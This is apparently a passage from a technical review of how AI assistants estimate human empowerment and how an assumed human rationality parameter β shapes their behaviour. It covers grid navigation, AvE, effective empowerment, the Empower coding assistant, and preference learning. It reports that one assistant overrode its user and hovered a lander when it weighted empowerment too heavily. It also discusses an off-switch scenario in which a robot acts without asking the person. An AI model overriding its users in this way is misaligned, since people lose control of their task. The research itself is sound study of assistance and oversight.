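At β = 100, the distance between two cells is almost the same as the number of steps. As β falls, the corners of the grid become easier to reach, and the distances between them shrink relative to other distances, even though the corners are the furthest apart in steps. An agent heading for a corner can keep moving in roughly the right direction and let the walls correct its mistakes, but to stop in the middle it has to detect where it is. On a five-by-five grid, the centre is four steps from a corner, but travelling to the corner uses 1.42 bits of information and travelling back uses 5.42 bits.

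This can reverse the ranking of two goals. For a perfect chooser who starts in one corner of that grid, the centre is four steps away and the opposite corner eight. Now suppose the agent must use the same mix of moves on every square. To reach the opposite corner, it can toss a coin between the two helpful directions, and it arrives after about 10 steps on average. No single direction leads to the centre from everywhere, and an agent that moves in all four directions equally often needs 36 steps on average. (These averages follow from the rules of the grid and are not results from the paper.)

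The best route also changes with β. On a seven-by-seven grid with diagonal moves allowed, Archer and colleagues set β to 0.07 and sent the agent to a square next to the centre. Going through a corner first reduced the total cost by about 19%. At β = 0.01, a detour could reduce the cost even when the goal was one step away. The cost of moving from a corner to the next square along the edge was 73.9 directly, but 10.9 through the diagonal neighbour.

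The direct journey took so much effort because the agent followed nearly the same policy on every square. In the corner, that policy made the one useful move only about 1.6% of the time. The detour let the agent use a different policy for each of its two legs. Archer and colleagues acknowledge that switching policies also takes effort, which the calculation left out, so the detour would save less effort than calculated.

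These results concern how hard it is to reach one goal at a time and include no empowerment estimate, but they suggest that changing β could reverse the ranking of two states. Standard empowerment on an open grid is lower near walls, because some moves have no effect there. At low β, the walls help the agent, and Archer and colleagues found that corners often served as waypoints. A measure based on how easily a person can attain their goals might therefore rank a corner above an open square at low β and below it at high β.

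The direction of the effect depends on what happens when the agent hits a wall. Archer and colleagues expect that if this carried a large penalty, an erratic agent would avoid the edges and find corners harder to reach. Their β multiplies a number of steps, so its values cannot be compared with the reference range. They propose testing the theory by asking people to estimate distances after navigating a maze, but their results come only from simulations.

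### An assistant that assumes random actions

Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant in 2020 that estimates a person's empowerment by simulating many sequences of random actions by that person and measuring the variance of the final states. The assistant then acts to increase that variance. They call the method AvE, for "assistance via empowerment".

In terms of the free-energy model, the simulated person has a uniform default and β = 0, so they act at random. Random behaviour can still give an estimate close to capacity when the result of every action is certain, as on Salge and colleagues' open grid. Assuming β = 0 is therefore less of a problem for measuring influence on the world than for measuring goal attainment.

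Replacing information with variance can also mislead, because a higher variance doesn't always mean a higher capacity. If the floors of the four-button lift are numbered 1 to 4 and the passenger presses buttons at random, the variance of the final floor is 1.25 and the capacity is 2 bits. A lift that serves only floors 1 and 4 has a higher variance, 2.25, but a capacity of only 1 bit. A lift that ignores its buttons and stops at random also has a variance of 1.25, but its capacity is zero. Du and colleagues accept that the proxy works only if the noise is small and similar in every state.

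In a gridworld small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, using the proxy instead reduced the assistant's success rate by only 1%. Another assistant, which tried to infer the person's goal and sometimes got it wrong, failed in 18% of cases.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea with real users, who steered a simulated lander with an assistant's help. They varied how heavily the assistant weighted empowerment relative to landing successfully. More weight made the assistant focus on keeping the craft stable. With too much, it overrode the user and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. The experiment tested how heavily an assistant should weight empowerment, but not how the empowerment estimate depends on the user's β.

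### Assistants that learn from how people behave

Myers, Ellis and colleagues used the person's own behaviour instead of random actions in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their measure, "effective empowerment", is the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, given the current state. They calculate it using the policy the person follows rather than searching for the policy that maximises the information.

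The assistant learns this quantity by trial and error while it interacts with a simulated person. Neural networks estimate how likely each future state is, with and without knowledge of the person's latest action. The assistant receives a large reward if knowing the action makes the future much easier to predict. It doesn't need to be given the person's β, because the behaviour it observes already includes the person's mistakes.

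However, effective empowerment does not distinguish deliberate choices from random ones. For a single choice, it is the realised information in the chain of bounds, which did not change with β on the drinks machine. If the description of the current state includes the person's goal, effective empowerment can even fall as people choose better, because their actions become more predictable. With two reliable buttons and a known goal, it is 1 bit at β = 0, 0.28 bits at β = 3 and 0.01 bits at β = 7, and it would be zero for a perfect chooser.

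Myers and colleagues prove a connection with reward in which β appears explicitly. If the person chooses by the logit rule, then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e is about 2.718. The theorem requires the person's possible reward functions to be evenly spread, every state to be reachable, and the assistant to look far enough ahead. The last condition matters because the effect of a random button press can fade over time, while a person's goal keeps shaping where they end up.

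Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum reward for any amount of effective empowerment. That minimum is 2.3 times as high at β = 3 as at β = 7, and the guarantee becomes weaker towards the top of the reference range and disappears as β goes to infinity. This does not show that better choosers gain less from such an assistant, since the theorem sets only a minimum on their reward.

Myers and colleagues tested the assistant in a gridworld where a simulated person tries to reach a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually did about as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it earned much more reward than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

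They also used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals in a shared kitchen. The simulated human was a model trained to imitate human play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Variance after random actions | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
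| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The two methods also differ in how they measure influence and how they learn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of β or show that an assistant should avoid assuming β = 0. In further tests, Myers and colleagues found that it helped to have the estimate take account of the assistant's own action and to have the assistant plan ahead. They did not vary the rationality of the simulated person, and no real people took part.

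Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment for the coding assistant that programmers preferred 78% of the time. Their method, Empower, requires only finished text. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the rest of the program is. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold chosen by the designers.

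The language model that judges the text is not given the problem the program is meant to solve. The text it predicts well is therefore mostly text that a programmer would write for many different goals, such as the standard opening lines of a program. Empower assumes that writing such text gives the programmer little influence over the result.

This design has no β, but the consistency of the programmer's writing has a similar effect. At η = 4, the assistant writes 54 tokens (words or parts of words) before it stops if the model gives each successive token a probability of 95%, and 26 if it gives each one 90%. Someone who writes more erratically would therefore train an assistant that takes over less of their work. The method cannot distinguish text that is predictable out of habit from text that is predictable because a careful programmer has only one sensible way to continue, though those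 two people would be at opposite ends of the range of β.

For training, Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by a language model, which stood in for a human programmer. They then let the assistant work with a simulated programmer on 554 new problems. The nearest thing to a sensitivity test was a change of the model that played the programmer:

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Problems solved with Empower | Problems solved with the best alternative |
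|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |

Empower came first with both programmers, but its lead varied considerably. The two-point lead in the last row is about equal to the standard error of each figure. The two simulated programmers differ in skill, style and much else, so the comparison does not show the effect of changing β alone.

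The threshold also changed between experiments. The simulations used η = 0.32, which requires a total probability of at least 80%. For the study with 18 people, Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4 after a pilot, which allows a total probability as low as 6%. If each token has a probability of 95%, the first threshold allows 4 tokens and the second allows 54. They do not report results over a range of thresholds, so it is unclear how much the participants' preference depended on this choice.

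Even at the looser threshold, the assistant made fewer suggestions than the alternative, about 208 per participant instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the alternative, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. These results support stopping at decision points as a practical rule, regardless of how the rule relates to empowerment.

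### What happens when the assumed β is wrong

The most direct experiments on a misjudged β come from research on robots that learn what people want. Such a robot uses β to set how strongly each choice counts as evidence of the person's preferences. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with different values of β who demonstrated a task, compared two routes, or told a robot when to stop. The robot had 1,000 candidate descriptions of the person's preferences. It either assumed β = 1, fitted β to earlier choices made with a known goal, or was given the true value.

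When the simulated people chose very poorly, the robot that assumed β = 1 made much worse decisions than the robots that used the fitted β or the true β. When people chose better than it assumed, its performance suffered little. The robot that used the fitted β performed almost as well as the one that used the true β.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it because the probability of a mistaken choice under the person's true preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, their true preferences fit the data at least as well as any others, whatever β the robot assumes, so too low a value only makes the robot less certain.

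Suppose a robot is undecided about which of two options a person prefers, and the preferred one is better by one unit of value. If the person picks the wrong option by accident, the robot gives the wrong preference a probability of 73% when it assumes β = 1, 95% at β = 3 and 99.9% at β = 7.

A wrong β can also lead the robot to ask less informative questions. Ghosal and colleagues found that having people compare two routes was more informative than having them demonstrate one when they chose poorly, and less informative when they chose well. A person giving a demonstration can go wrong in many ways, and the robot learns little from most of those mistakes. In their study with seven people, fitting β helped most when the robot could choose between asking for a comparison and asking for a demonstration.

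Heitzig and Potham cite this work, but their assistant does not try to learn what the person wants, so it cannot mistake a slip for a preference. For such an assistant, whether overestimating or underestimating β does more harm depends on the decision.

For requests for confirmation, overestimating β was worse than underestimating it, as in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. With the two labelled buttons, underestimating it can be worse. An assistant that assumes β = 0.5 does one of the tasks itself instead of offering the buttons. If the person's β is really 3, this reduces their attainment power by 0.86 bits at ζ = 2. An assistant that overestimates β and offers the buttons to someone whose β is 0.5 reduces that person's attainment power by 0.37 bits.

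In the off-switch game, suppose a robot is 99% sure of its plan and the person has β = 7. If the robot assumes β = 3, it acts without asking. The expected value is slightly lower, at 0.980 instead of 0.989, but the person has no say in the decision. If the robot instead assumes β = 7 for a person whose β is 3, it asks when it would have done better to act, and the expected value falls from 0.980 to 0.943. Judged by expected value alone, the robot should err towards a low β, as Ghosal and colleagues advise, but a designer who wants to keep people in control has a reason to err towards a high one.
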